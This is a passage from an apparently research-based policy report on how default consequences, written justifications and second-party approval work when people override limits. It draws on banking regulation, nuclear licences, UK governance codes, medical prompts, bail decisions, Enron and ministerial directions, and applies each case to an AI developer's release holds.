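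The reported figures were also too optimistic. Failed banks in the crisis had a median of $1.76 in equity for every $100 of assets one quarter before they failed. In the 1980s and early 1990s the median was minus $1.03, so regulators were now closing banks while they still had some capital on paper. But when the FDIC had the assets of 190 failed banks valued for immediate sale, the median discount was 36%, so $100 of reported assets at a typical bank would have sold for about $64. Sale prices in a crisis exaggerate the eventual loss, but the gap is still far too big for a 2% limit to cover.

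Some of the forbearance that regulators used to show after the deadline started to run may now occur before it starts. Banks were slow to recognise bad loans, and often corrected their reports only after examiners insisted. The inspectors general found that 69 of 314 undercapitalised banks under FDIC supervision had amended their reports. An examiner who accepts an optimistic valuation gives a bank more time without documenting an exception or asking the FDIC, much as a developer can avoid a hold by changing how it scores a test. The count of 12 late closures would not include any such delays.

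Congress had tried to deal with the late signal through a companion provision, section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. It originally required numerical standards for a bank's asset quality and earnings, with formal action against banks that fell short. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the numerical requirement and let regulators issue the standards as guidelines. They did so but rarely used them. Between January 2006 and March 2010, the OCC asked 21 institutions for plans under section 39, and the other agencies made almost no use of it.

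During the same crisis, the same agencies closed banks on a mandatory deadline but left an optional power mostly unused. This is good evidence that the default mattered, though not proof. Regulators said their other enforcement powers were faster and served the same purpose, and most troubled banks did receive some formal order. But GAO found that, among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28% had faced no enforcement action other than prompt corrective action until the last 90 days before failure.

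Regulators could have used an earlier trigger. GAO tested other indicators and found that a large rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. It recommended that regulators consider adding triggers of this kind. But a bank with a 7.8% chance of failing will usually survive, so closing it would be unjustified. Similarly, the inspectors general counted 679 banks that were on the official list of problem banks but never became undercapitalised, and only 25 of these had failed by the end of 2010. Supervision may have rescued some of the others, but many were probably never close to failing.

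The timing of a trigger therefore limits how severe its default can be. By the time a bank's equity has fallen to 2%, few alarms are false, so the law can require closure and make exceptions difficult. An early trigger produces many more false alarms, so it needs a milder default, such as a freeze on growth, or an override that is easier to get. Like a capital ratio, a hacking test run only after training gives a late warning, because any dangerous model already exists by then. Testing partway through training would give more warning. A sensible default at that stage might be to start building the protections, and to hold back release only if the final score breaches the limit.

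### Shutdown clocks at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have a much faster trigger. A reactor's licence includes *technical specifications*, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running. When something on the list breaks, the plant has a limited time to fix it. For example, a plant might have 72 hours to repair an emergency diesel generator before its operators must begin shutting the reactor down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't have to order the shutdown. The operators know the deadline from the moment the generator fails, and they violate the licence if they keep the reactor running past it without beginning a shutdown.

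The NRC acknowledges that the people who wrote a plant's licence could not foresee everything that might go wrong over the plant's lifetime. It can therefore issue a *notice of enforcement discretion*, by which its staff agree not to enforce a particular requirement for a time. The plant has to request one. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules*, the plant must assess the problem's safety significance and possible consequences, propose compensatory measures, explain why it needs the length of time requested, and give its basis for concluding that public health, safety and the environment will not suffer.

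The deadline keeps running while the NRC's staff consider the request, and the requirement stays in force unless they agree not to enforce it. A plant that submits a poor case on the last afternoon may therefore have to start shutting down while the staff are still asking questions. Applying the default while the override is under consideration puts time pressure on the applicant.

The NRC can issue a notice when a plant's breach of the requirement is temporary and nonrecurring and a formal change to the licence is not practical. A plant that keeps having the same problem should therefore apply to amend its licence, so that the NRC can examine the rule itself. This keeps repeated overrides from becoming an unapproved new rule. The NRC can also issue a notice because of severe weather or another natural event. It then weighs the dangers of not operating, such as losing electricity during a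 storm, against the radiological and other hazards of continuing. The staff must still determine that the decision will not compromise safety.

Earlier NRC guidance states that a plant with a notice is still violating its licence, even though the agency has chosen not to enforce it for a specified period, and that staff should take whatever enforcement action is appropriate. The plant may get the extra three days and still face enforcement action over the poor maintenance that made them necessary. An AI developer could copy this by keeping every breach on its record after an override. A team with five justified overrides in a year would then still have to explain why its models kept exceeding the limit.

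### Who carries out the default

Neither a bank nor a nuclear plant can grant itself an exception. A bank's regulator closes it, while a plant's own operators shut down the reactor and the NRC decides whether to excuse them if they do not. The nuclear arrangement is quicker because the people nearest the equipment can act at once, but it depends on the NRC finding out about violations and being willing to punish them.

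Another risk of giving the job to an outsider is that the outsider may do nothing. In the 1980s bank regulators already had the power to act against failing banks but often chose to work with them instead. Much of prompt corrective action therefore constrains the regulators. It gives them a deadline, makes them write down their reasons for missing it, and requires the FDIC's agreement. A developer that hands its release hold to the security team should expect the same problem, since the team works with the product staff every day and may not want to cause a missed launch. The team would need a deadline for deciding and someone else's agreement before it could lift the hold.

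Banks and nuclear plants also cannot dismiss the officials who refuse them. Inside a company, a chief executive who cannot get an override may be able to replace the head of security, unless the board has to approve the removal. The 105 closures within 90 days came from regulators acting under a statute, so they are weak evidence that a company's own staff would hold out against its leaders.

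## Written justification

An executive who has to write down why a model should ship despite a 64% score may find that the case looks weak and decide to wait. Another may have already decided, and writing the justification won't change that. Either could give good reasons or useless ones, so whether writing a justification changes decisions is a separate question from whether the reasons are good.

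Companies, doctors and judges have had to give reasons for setting aside a default, mostly without needing anyone else to agree. A British company that departs from the corporate governance code only has to publish its reasons, and a doctor who dismisses a drug warning often only has to type one. A bank regulator who wants to keep a failing bank open, by contrast, needs the FDIC's agreement as well as a written argument. The cases that don't require a second party's agreement show roughly what written reasons achieve on their own.

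### What companies write

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), the largest early study of comply or explain, examined 245 companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London. It left out financial companies, which have their own regulators. The study checked whether each company's annual reports between December 1998 and June 2004 showed that it followed eight provisions of the Combined Code. One provision called for a "senior independent director", a board member outside management to whom people could take concerns about the chairman. Another called for notice periods of a year or less in executives' contracts. The 1,286 reports obtained gave 10,288 chances to comply.

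Companies complied in about 85% of these cases, and the rate rose from 77% at the start to 91% at the end. The largest increases were in the two provisions that were new or much stricter than in the Cadbury code. For example, the share of companies with one-year notice periods rose from 35% to 80%. There was no comparison group of similar companies outside the code, so other pressures may explain part of the rise, but the pattern suggests that the code changed some boards' behaviour.

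That left 1,576 departures, whose explanations Faure-Grimaud and colleagues sorted into three grades. The worst was no explanation, which broke the letter of the code as well as its spirit. A general explanation gave a reason but no details particular to the company. A specific explanation described circumstances that a reader could check. BBA gave a specific explanation in 1998, when it had no senior independent director because three new non-executives had joined within the past year and the board wanted time to settle before choosing one. Reuters said the next year only that it considered the appointment unnecessary at present, which gave shareholders nothing to check.

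Companies gave no explanation for 17% of departures. For most provisions, they gave a specific reason for only about a fifth of departures. They gave specific reasons most often for departures on the senior independent director (more than 40%) and least often for those on nomination committees (14%). In a typical hundred cases, companies complied in about ninety, departed without explanation in two, gave a general reason in six and gave a specific one in two.

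Even the top grade is generous, because the researchers did not judge whether a specific reason was a good one. When Arcot and Bruno checked what facts they could, some were wrong. An executive's claim that a model had succeeded only on tasks with published solutions would count as specific even if nobody had checked the tasks.

Specific reasons became more common after 2001, around the time of the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but individual companies rarely improved their explanations. Most repeated the same explanation every year until they complied. The average quality of explanations rose because companies with poor ones started complying sooner than the others.

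The companies that had complied and then stopped are the most informative cases for override design, because they moved away from a default they were already following. Many other departures were old arrangements that a board had never got round to changing. Most of the companies that stopped complying gave no explanation, and only one in the whole sample gave a specific reason for a change that wasn't temporary.

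### Shareholders who didn't read

The UK corporate governance code leaves enforcement to shareholders. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, notes that no regulator was responsible for assessing companies' statements, and asks whether one should be. If shareholders ignore the explanations, a company has little reason to write good ones.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues looked in share prices for signs that investors read companies' explanations. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons for not complying returned about 5% a year more than shares in companies that gave general reasons or none. In a companion analysis that adjusted for company size and how the market valued each company's assets, the gap was more than 12%. Investors who were reading the explanations should have bought shares in the first group and sold shares in the second, which would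 have narrowed the gap.

A gap of 12% a year is suspiciously large. The analysis did not allow for momentum (the tendency of rising shares to keep rising), which by its own account probably differed between the groups. Better evidence of indifference is that companies could publish the same weak paragraph year after year. When shareholders did apply pressure, they pushed for compliance, usually after something had gone wrong.

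That pressure could come late, as it did at the supermarket chain Morrison. The company departed from six of the eight provisions and gave poor reasons or none, and shareholders apparently didn't object while it was doing well. In 2004 it took over a rival, Safeway, and then issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed by three more. Its first non-executive director arrived in March 2005, and four others had joined by September. By then shareholders wanted a different board, and a better explanation of the old one would hardly have satisfied them.

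For each provision, the researchers also compared the number of specific explanations with the number of unexplained departures, as a rough measure of whether the freedom to depart was worth having. For three provisions, including the one requiring a minimum share of non-executive directors, unexplained departures outnumbered specifically explained ones. The researchers concluded that little would be lost by making two of these compulsory, since nearly every company already complied. An AI developer could make the same comparison for each of its limits. If leaders repeatedly override a limit and almost never give a specific reason, an automatic response may be better.

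### Fewer departures, and some hidden ones

The FRC now reviews a sample of company reports every year. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) found that 25 of 100 companies disclosed a departure from at least one provision, down from 73 in 2022 and 63 in 2023. The number had already fallen to 28 in 2024, which the *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes mainly to a single provision, under which executives should get pension contributions in line with the rest of the workforce. Companies had been unable to comply until old contracts ran out, so most of the fall had little to do with how they thought about the code.

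The number then rose again, to 39 of 100, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). That review was the first under a new version of the code, it used a new sample of companies, and the FRC had spent years telling boards that departures were welcome. Any of these could have raised the number.

The FRC does not grade explanations as the 2005 study did, so nobody can say whether the share of specific reasons has grown from a fifth. In 2023 the FRC found unexplained departures and companies that said when they would comply but not why they hadn't, according to FM magazine's *UK FRC*. The FRC (2025) said that explanations were increasingly clear and specific to the company. A year later, it called their quality inconsistent and still in need of improvement.

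In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC lists five marks of a good explanation:

1. It names the provision and describes the circumstances behind the departure.
2. It gives a convincing rationale for what the company is doing instead.
3. It considers the risks of that alternative and describes any steps to reduce them.
4. It states whether the company intends to comply, and when.
5. It is understandable and persuasive.

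A common departure is to keep a chair who was not independent on appointment. One company justified this by saying that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair still led the board effectively. By the FRC's standard, the company should also have explained why the chair was not independent, why a new chair might not do as well, what could go wrong when directors are reluctant to challenge the chair, and what plans it had for a successor. Writing all this would take some thought and might reveal to a board that it had no succession plan.

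But an explanation can have nearly all these marks and still accompany a poor decision. The FRC's 2025 review contrasts two explanations from companies that had skipped the outside review of the board's performance that the code recommends at least every three years. In the weaker one, the company says only that an anonymous internal questionnaire was good enough. In the stronger one, the company explains that its outside review had been due in 2021, but so many directors had changed that a committee decided each year that it would be of limited benefit. The company had done internal reviews with a third-party survey instead, and would decide during 2025 what to do next. This explanation is far more informative, but the outside review was still at least three years late and had no date set.

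Some companies avoid explaining a departure by not admitting to it, like those the FRC found wrongly claiming full compliance. This is probably because, as the FRC (2026) reports, companies, investors and their advisers have become suspicious of departures. Companies therefore declare full compliance even where a different arrangement would suit them better, and readers learn little from their reports about their governance.

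Only people who admit to departing from the default consequence have to explain why, so a heavier requirement gives them more reason not to admit it. A developer that records no overrides under a demanding procedure should check a few releases to see whether the limits held.

### Reasons at the moment of decision

Companies usually explain a departure in an annual report, months after making it. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Daniella Meeker and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial that tested the effect of asking for a reason during the decision. The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, though the drugs rarely help, and each unnecessary course exposes the patient to side effects and encourages resistant bacteria.

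One of the study's three interventions was "accountable justification". When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for an infection that didn't call for one, a prompt appeared with a box for a reason. Whatever the clinician typed went into the patient's medical record as an "antibiotic justification note". If the clinician typed nothing, the record would read "No justification given". The clinician could still prescribe the drug either way. If the clinician cancelled the order, no note appeared.

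Over 18 months, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% at practices with this prompt, and from 24.1% to 13.1% at control practices. The difference between the two falls was 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) gives a higher figure of one unnecessary prescription prevented for every eight patients, but a 7-point difference is about one in fourteen visits.

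Prescribing also fell at practices that received no prompt, by more than half as much as at the justification practices, perhaps because all the clinicians had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. A small pilot of the same interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows how a comparison without controls could mislead. Prescribing for the infections that least needed antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, almost the same fall as in the later trial, but the researchers could not link it to any one intervention. A company that sees overrides drop after it introduces written justifications should remember that it probably also held training sessions, sent memos and made everyone nervous, any of which could have contributed to the drop.

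The trial doesn't establish why the prompt worked. The prompt reminded clinicians of the guideline, gave them something tedious to type, and put their reasoning where colleagues would see it. Another intervention in the trial interrupted clinicians with a list of alternative treatments but did not ask for a reason. Its estimated effect was 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant. Asking for a reason may have added to the effect of the interruption, but the two estimates are too close to be sure.

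Most of the effect disappeared after the prompts stopped. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reported that inappropriate prescribing rose relative to the control practices over the following 12 months. In the full results, which Jeffrey Linder and colleagues published that year, the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% at the justification practices and kept falling at the control practices, from 14.2% to 11.8%, so the gap shrank from about 8 percentage points to less than 2.

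The trial's third intervention had a more lasting effect. Clinicians got a monthly email telling them whether they were among the "top performers" with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. A year after the emails stopped, their rate was 6.3%, still little more than half the rate at the control practices. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers suggested that these clinicians had come to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor. Writing reasons apparently did less to change how clinicians saw themselves.

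The effect of comparison with peers also fades. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports that antibiotic prescribing in 29 practices fell from 35.2% before a programme of education and peer feedback to 23.0% during it. Prescribing then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback ended, reversing about half the improvement.

This kind of rebound matters less for a developer than for a temporary health programme, because an override procedure normally has no end date. But it does mean that a developer shouldn't stop requiring written reasons after two good years because everyone seems to have learned the lesson.

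### Warnings that doctors click through

Hospitals have much more experience with another kind of prompt, and most of it is discouraging. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, and warns the doctor of any conflict. The doctor can override the warning, often by giving a reason. A literature review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

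In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Amy Grizzle and colleagues (2007) analysed almost 292,000 overrides at six medical centres for American veterans. The system required a reason for overriding the most serious warnings, but the researchers classed 53% of the responses as "no reason provided" and rated only 20% as useful to anyone checking the order. Another common response was that the patient was already taking the combination, which shows that earlier doctors had accepted the risk but not why.

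Many overrides of medication alerts are correct, because the software warns about conflicts that don't matter for the particular patient. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports that reviewers judged 53% of a sample of overrides appropriate. More worryingly, doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about kidney function at similar rates (77% and 78%), although 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides were.

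The alerts therefore did little to separate harmful cases from benign ones. Doctors dismissed warranted warnings about as often as unwarranted ones, presumably because both looked the same on screen.

Making the alerts harder to override has its own dangers. In a 2010 trial, Brian Strom and colleagues made it nearly impossible to order the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with warfarin. Clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% under the usual procedure. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for treatment they needed.

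### A presumption that wore off

In Kentucky, a judge decides after an arrest whether the defendant may go home before trial and whether the defendant must pay money bail first. Pretrial officers calculate a risk score that reflects how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. A 2011 law required judges to consider the score and made release without payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default by giving a reason, which could be short.

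In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) examined the results using data on more than a million criminal cases. When the law took effect, judges released noticeably more people without money bail. But the share of defendants who got out before trial rose only slightly, probably in part because some of those who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Over the following years, judges drifted back towards their old habits, and much of the change disappeared.

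The clinicians in the antibiotic trial went back to their old habits after the prompts stopped. The Kentucky judges went back to theirs while the law still required them to give reasons, which is a worse sign for anyone relying on written justification. A new requirement can get people's attention for a while because it is new, so a developer that evaluates its procedure on the first few breaches may overestimate how well it will keep working.

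Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crimes before trial increased along with releases. Some of the judges' overrides may therefore have been sensible, and the drift alone can't tell us how many were mistakes. But having to give a reason was not enough to keep judges following a presumption they disagreed with.

Judges' incentives help to explain this. Kentucky elects its judges, and newspapers may report it when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime. If a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble, the judge will probably never find out. Writing a brief note about flight risk is a small burden compared with the risk of bad publicity. Executives deciding whether to release an AI model face similar pressure, but toward release, because a delayed launch is visible at once while the harm a model does may appear only later.

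Brief reasons also make it hard to see whether people use overrides consistently. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the presumption for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A phrase like "flight risk" fits nearly any defendant, so nobody reading one file at a time would notice the difference. Similarly, if a developer's overrides all cite "low marginal risk," the developer would need to compare them side by side to find out whether the phrase meant the same thing for a minor update as for its biggest launch of the year.

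### Why some reasons matter more than others

The antibiotic prompt changed decisions, at least while it lasted, but the drug alerts mostly did not, even though both interrupted a doctor at a computer and asked for a reason. One difference is who would read the reason. Clinicians in the antibiotic trial knew that their note would stay in the patient's record under an awkward heading, and that the next colleague to open the record would see it. At the veterans' medical centres, a pharmacist checking the order could see the doctor's reason, but many doctors evidently did not expect trouble for entering a meaningless one.

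*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to somebody. The expectation made them think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know the audience's views, and when the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and had a legitimate reason to ask. People who knew the audience's views tended to move towards them, and those who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done.

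"Comply or explain" does poorly by this standard, because companies write their explanations after the event for shareholders who mostly want to see compliance. A developer could do better by asking for the reasons before anyone has announced a launch date, and by choosing a reader who understands the test and has not taken a side. An executive who writes for a chief executive known to want the launch will probably argue for launching.

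Peers' norms also matter. "No justification given" embarrasses a doctor because other doctors agree that a cold does not need antibiotics. Kentucky's judges had no such agreement about the presumption, and many were presumably still setting bail in the old way. Norms can also discourage honest reasons, as when British companies learned that claiming full compliance attracted less suspicion than giving a good explanation. In a company where everybody admires people who ship on time, writing "a competitor is launching next week" will embarrass nobody, however little it has to do with the risk.

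People probably give worse reasons when they have to give them often. A doctor who sees dozens of warnings a week learns to dismiss them without reading, and a judge who sets bail all day will reuse the same few phrases. This is a reason to set limits that are rarely breached. But infrequent explanations can be careless too, as when British companies had to explain themselves only once a year and many copied the previous year's paragraph. To encourage fresh thinking, a developer could use the template for reasons to require that each justification state what has changed since the previous one.

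The default in the antibiotic trial was also easier to accept than it would be in a release decision. A clinician who cancelled the order lost very little, since the patient might be disappointed but would usually recover just as quickly, and the clinician would have followed the guideline. Holding back a model for two months can cost a company a great deal of money. The 7-point fall is therefore good evidence that having to give written reasons can sway people who mildly prefer to override, but weak evidence about leaders who badly want to launch. The Kentucky judges, who had more to lose by following the default, may be a better guide to how those leaders would act.

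No one in these cases routinely had the power to reject a bad reason. A colleague who read a weak antibiotic note could think less of its author, but the patient already had the prescription. Shareholders could vote against directors at the next annual meeting, long after the departure. By contrast, the nuclear plants described earlier had to start shutting down if they sent the NRC a weak case. In the worked example, a form that nobody checked was worse than leaving leaders to their discretion, while a review that had the same overhead and turned down the harmful cases was better. Both could use the same form, so the improvement comes entirely from the reviewer's power to reject.

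## Approval by a second party or the board

A reviewer with the power to reject overrides can be useful without catching every bad one. In the worked example, a review that approved everything was worse than discretion, and one that never made a mistake was much better. If the reviewer approves every benign request and leaders bear the full burden of each review, refusing a third of the harmful requests is enough to match discretion. Once the reviewer refuses more than half, leaders in the harmful case do better by pausing without requesting an override, and the expected loss is as low as with a perfect reviewer.

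A long run of approvals is hard to interpret because leaders may bring only good cases to a strict reviewer, whose record will then look much like that of someone who approves everything. To tell the two apart, an outsider would have to find out what the reviewer knew, what they asked, and what would have happened after a refusal.

The effect of a refusal depends on the second party's power. With a *veto*, an executive decides to release the model and the head of security can stop it. With a *joint signature*, both must approve the release, so it waits if the head of security is on holiday, and both are accountable for it afterwards. With a *supermajority vote*, a group decides, and more than a bare majority must agree. If the threshold is two-thirds of a five-member board, two members who object can keep the hold in place. With *forced responsibility*, the head of security cannot stop the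 release but can refuse to lift the hold until the chief executive orders it in writing.

### Enron's three waivers

The energy company Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its code of conduct barred employees from profiting personally from a company that did business with Enron, but the chief executive could waive the ban after finding that an arrangement would not harm Enron's interests. In 1999 the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run a partnership called LJM1 that would trade with Enron. He would be on both sides of each deal, and he knew what Enron wanted to sell and how urgently it needed to sell.

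Kenneth Lay, the chief executive, agreed to the waiver and asked the board to ratify it, although the company's rules did not require ratification. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the idea of asking the board may have come from Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. In May 1999 an Andersen accountant called the plan "terrible from a business point of view". David Duncan, an Andersen partner, agreed, but replied that Andersen would require the board's approval before accepting the plan.

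Enron's directors approved three waivers in 16 months. They received the LJM1 proposal by fax three days before a telephone meeting, without the Finance Committee's usual prior review. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and an investment in a Middle Eastern power plant. Enron's financial quarter was due to end two days after the meeting, and the first deal with LJM1 was supposed to protect reported profits from a fall in the price of a technology stock.

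*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which examined the partnerships on the board's behalf, found that the safeguards grew with each waiver.

| Date and partnership | How directors considered it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 1999, LJM1 | One-hour telephone meeting of the board | Lay and Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, to represent Enron if the terms changed |
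| 11–12 October 1999, LJM2 | 90-minute Finance Committee meeting, then the board | Chief accounting officer and chief risk officer to approve every deal, with a yearly review by the Audit Committee |
| 6–7 October 2000, LJM3 | Finance Committee, then the board, with less debate | Skilling to approve every deal too, with quarterly reviews by the Finance Committee and a review of Fastow's pay |

The terms of the first LJM1 deal changed, but Powers and colleagues found no evidence that Lay or Skilling had approved the changes. For later deals, the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer, Rick Buy, reviewed the documents for narrow questions of procedure and risk. Neither checked whether a deal was fair to Enron. Directors assumed that Skilling was checking for fairness, but he later testified that nobody had required him to approve the deals. One of Enron's lawyers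 tried several times to get his signature and failed. Some deals had no approval form, and others closed before anyone had finished the paperwork.

In at least 13 deals, the people negotiating for Enron reported to Fastow. Jeff McMahon, Enron's treasurer and one of Fastow's subordinates, complained to Skilling in March 2000. He wrote in his notes for the meeting that he was under pressure to agree to a deal he thought was bad for the company, and that "Bonuses do get affected". Skilling remembered the conversation as only about McMahon's pay.

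The board's committees did little to make up for this. In February 2000, Causey gave the Audit Committee a single sheet that listed eight of the previous year's ten deals, with a brief description of each. Powers and colleagues heard that such reviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes, while the Senate investigators put them at 15 to 30. Committee members never asked to see the approval forms, though most were only a few pages long. The Finance Committee did only one of its quarterly reviews.

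The review of Fastow's pay could have exposed the problem. He had told directors that he spent about three hours a week on the partnerships, and several of them expected him to earn modest amounts. In October 2000 the Finance Committee asked the Compensation Committee to check how much he earned. The Compensation Committee's chairman, Charles LeMaistre, asked a company official for the outside income of all the top officers, without naming Fastow because he did not want to start gossip. He asked again, received nothing, and dropped the matter. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on the partnerships, LeMaistre called Fastow, who said he had received $45 million. The directors put Fastow on leave the next day.

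Fastow had also misled them. In May 2000 he told the Finance Committee that LJM2 expected a return of about 18%, but that October he showed its investors a projection of 51%. Directors could not act on information that he kept from them. They did know about the conflict of interest from the start, though, and Powers and Troubh concluded that one needing so many controls "should not have been approved in the first place". (Winokur, the inquiry's other member, had chaired the Finance Committee and left the judgement of the board to them.)

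Andersen and the board also relied on each other. Andersen wanted the board's approval before it would accept the partnerships, and several directors were reassured because they believed Andersen was reviewing the deals. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed suggesting a special committee to check whether the deals were fair. Two of them met the Audit Committee a week later, but the inquiry found no evidence that they raised any concerns. An AI developer could repeat this mistake if its security team agrees to a release because the board will review it, and the board approves it because the security team has agreed.

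Enron's directors had a full veto and did not use it. By the time they voted on LJM2, Fastow had arranged for the investment bank Merrill Lynch to market it, and the bank released the sales document the day after the vote. Refusing then would have embarrassed the company as well as Fastow. A board will find it easier to refuse an override if executives have to request it before they promise customers a release date.

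### When both deciders gain

The *four-eyes principle*, a common rule against corruption, requires two people to agree to a decision. The hope is that at least one of them will be honest, or will worry that the other is. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schickora tested the rule in a bribery game, where an official can take money to make a choice that helps the briber and hurts others. Officials who decided in pairs were more corrupt than those who decided alone. Schickora analysed the messages partners sent each other and found that arguments about their own profit had displaced concern for others.

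Anna Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch also found, in *Do Two Bribe Less Than One?* (2019), that adding a second decider can fail to reduce bribery. A die-rolling experiment by Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi, in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), helps to explain why. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then did the same. Both earned money only if the numbers matched. Pairs reported matches 48% more often than people who rolled and reported alone, and there was less blatant lying when the partners did not stand to gain equally.

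These were short games for small sums, and nobody playing them could lose a job or had to defend a decision to a regulator. They are also a poor guide to how reviewers who gain nothing by agreeing would behave. But they suggest that a joint signature from the heads of product and sales would add very little protection, since both want the launch. It might be worse than one signature, because each can treat the other's agreement as a sign that the release is acceptable.

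### A supermajority over one weekend

American banking law requires much broader agreement for one of its overrides. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally handle the failure at the least cost to its insurance fund. It may not protect deposits above the insured limit of $250,000 if that would increase the fund's losses. The *systemic risk exception* sets the least-cost rule aside when following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and some other action would reduce the harm.

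At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury secretary then decides, in consultation with the president, and can refuse an exception that both boards support. The FDIC's board has five seats and the Federal Reserve's has seven, so if there are no vacancies, two FDIC board members or three Federal Reserve board members can block an exception.

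Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, when about 88% of its deposits were uninsured, and Signature Bank failed that Sunday. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved an exception for each bank that day, after both boards unanimously recommended it. The process took roughly two days, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025).

The law requires the secretary to document each exception, notify Congress and keep the papers for GAO, which must review them. GAO found that the two boards had based their recommendations on six expected harms:

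- withdrawals from other banks
- pressure on those banks' cash
- less lending
- disruption to businesses that could not reach their money
- a loss of confidence in similar banks
- damage to the wider economy

Over the weekend, staff had collected current figures on withdrawals from the banks they supervised, watched market prices and gathered information from companies. Treasury staff had studied banks' public filings and talked to asset managers and venture capital representatives.

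Two boards and a cabinet secretary reached a documented decision in a weekend, on a question at least as urgent as most product launches. An executive who says there is no time to consult a second party should have to explain why a software release cannot wait two days. The agencies had advantages that many companies lack, though, including large expert staffs and the authority to demand data from banks.

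The unanimous votes do not show whether anyone would have blocked a weak case. The approvers also shared much of their information. Before the FDIC's board met, FDIC lawyers sent the supporting papers to staff at the Treasury and two other agencies and made revisions. Sharing papers saves time in an emergency, but an error in them can mislead every approver. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC also had some interest in the outcome, because they had been the main federal supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, respectively. An advantage of requiring both boards' approval was that neither agency could use the exception for the bank it had supervised without the other's support.

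GAO concluded that protecting the depositors probably helped to prevent further instability, but it could not separate this effect from that of an emergency lending programme announced on the same day. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion in losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The FDIC must by law recover such losses by charging other banks. Congress has since widened the scope of GAO's reviews and required a failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision.

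### Making the minister sign

Each British government department has an *accounting officer* who can make a minister order spending in writing but cannot veto it. The officer, usually the department's most senior civil servant, answers personally to Parliament for the department's use of public money. The officer applies four tests to significant proposals. Spending meets the *regularity* test if it has legal authority, and the *propriety* test if it meets Parliament's expectations about conduct and control. For *value for money*, the officer compares the proposal with the alternatives, including doing nothing. A proposal meets the *feasibility* test, a separate test since 2011, if the department can carry it out properly and on time.

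If a proposal fails a test, the officer raises the problem with the minister, who may change the plan or drop it. A minister who wants to go ahead anyway must give a formal written order, called a *ministerial direction*. The officer then carries out the policy, and the minister takes responsibility for the decision. Directions have covered spending ranging from a huge bank rescue scheme in 2009 to £500 for flights to a murder trial.

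Since 2011 the government's default has been to publish directions unless a matter must stay confidential, according to its *Ministerial Directions* page. Officers also send the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, and to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. For a confidential direction, the officer must tell the chairs of that committee and of the committee overseeing the department. The officer must also explain why secrecy is needed and when it is likely to end, according to a Treasury answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament.

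The number of directions rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government published none between 2011 and 2014. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020 (Civil Service World, *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*). Durrant (2021), writing for the institute, called the 2020 figure the highest ever and put the average over the previous decade at fewer than three a year. The government's list includes directions for every year from 2021 to 2026. Published counts are a minimum because the Treasury does not disclose information on confidential directions. In March 2026 it declined to say whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

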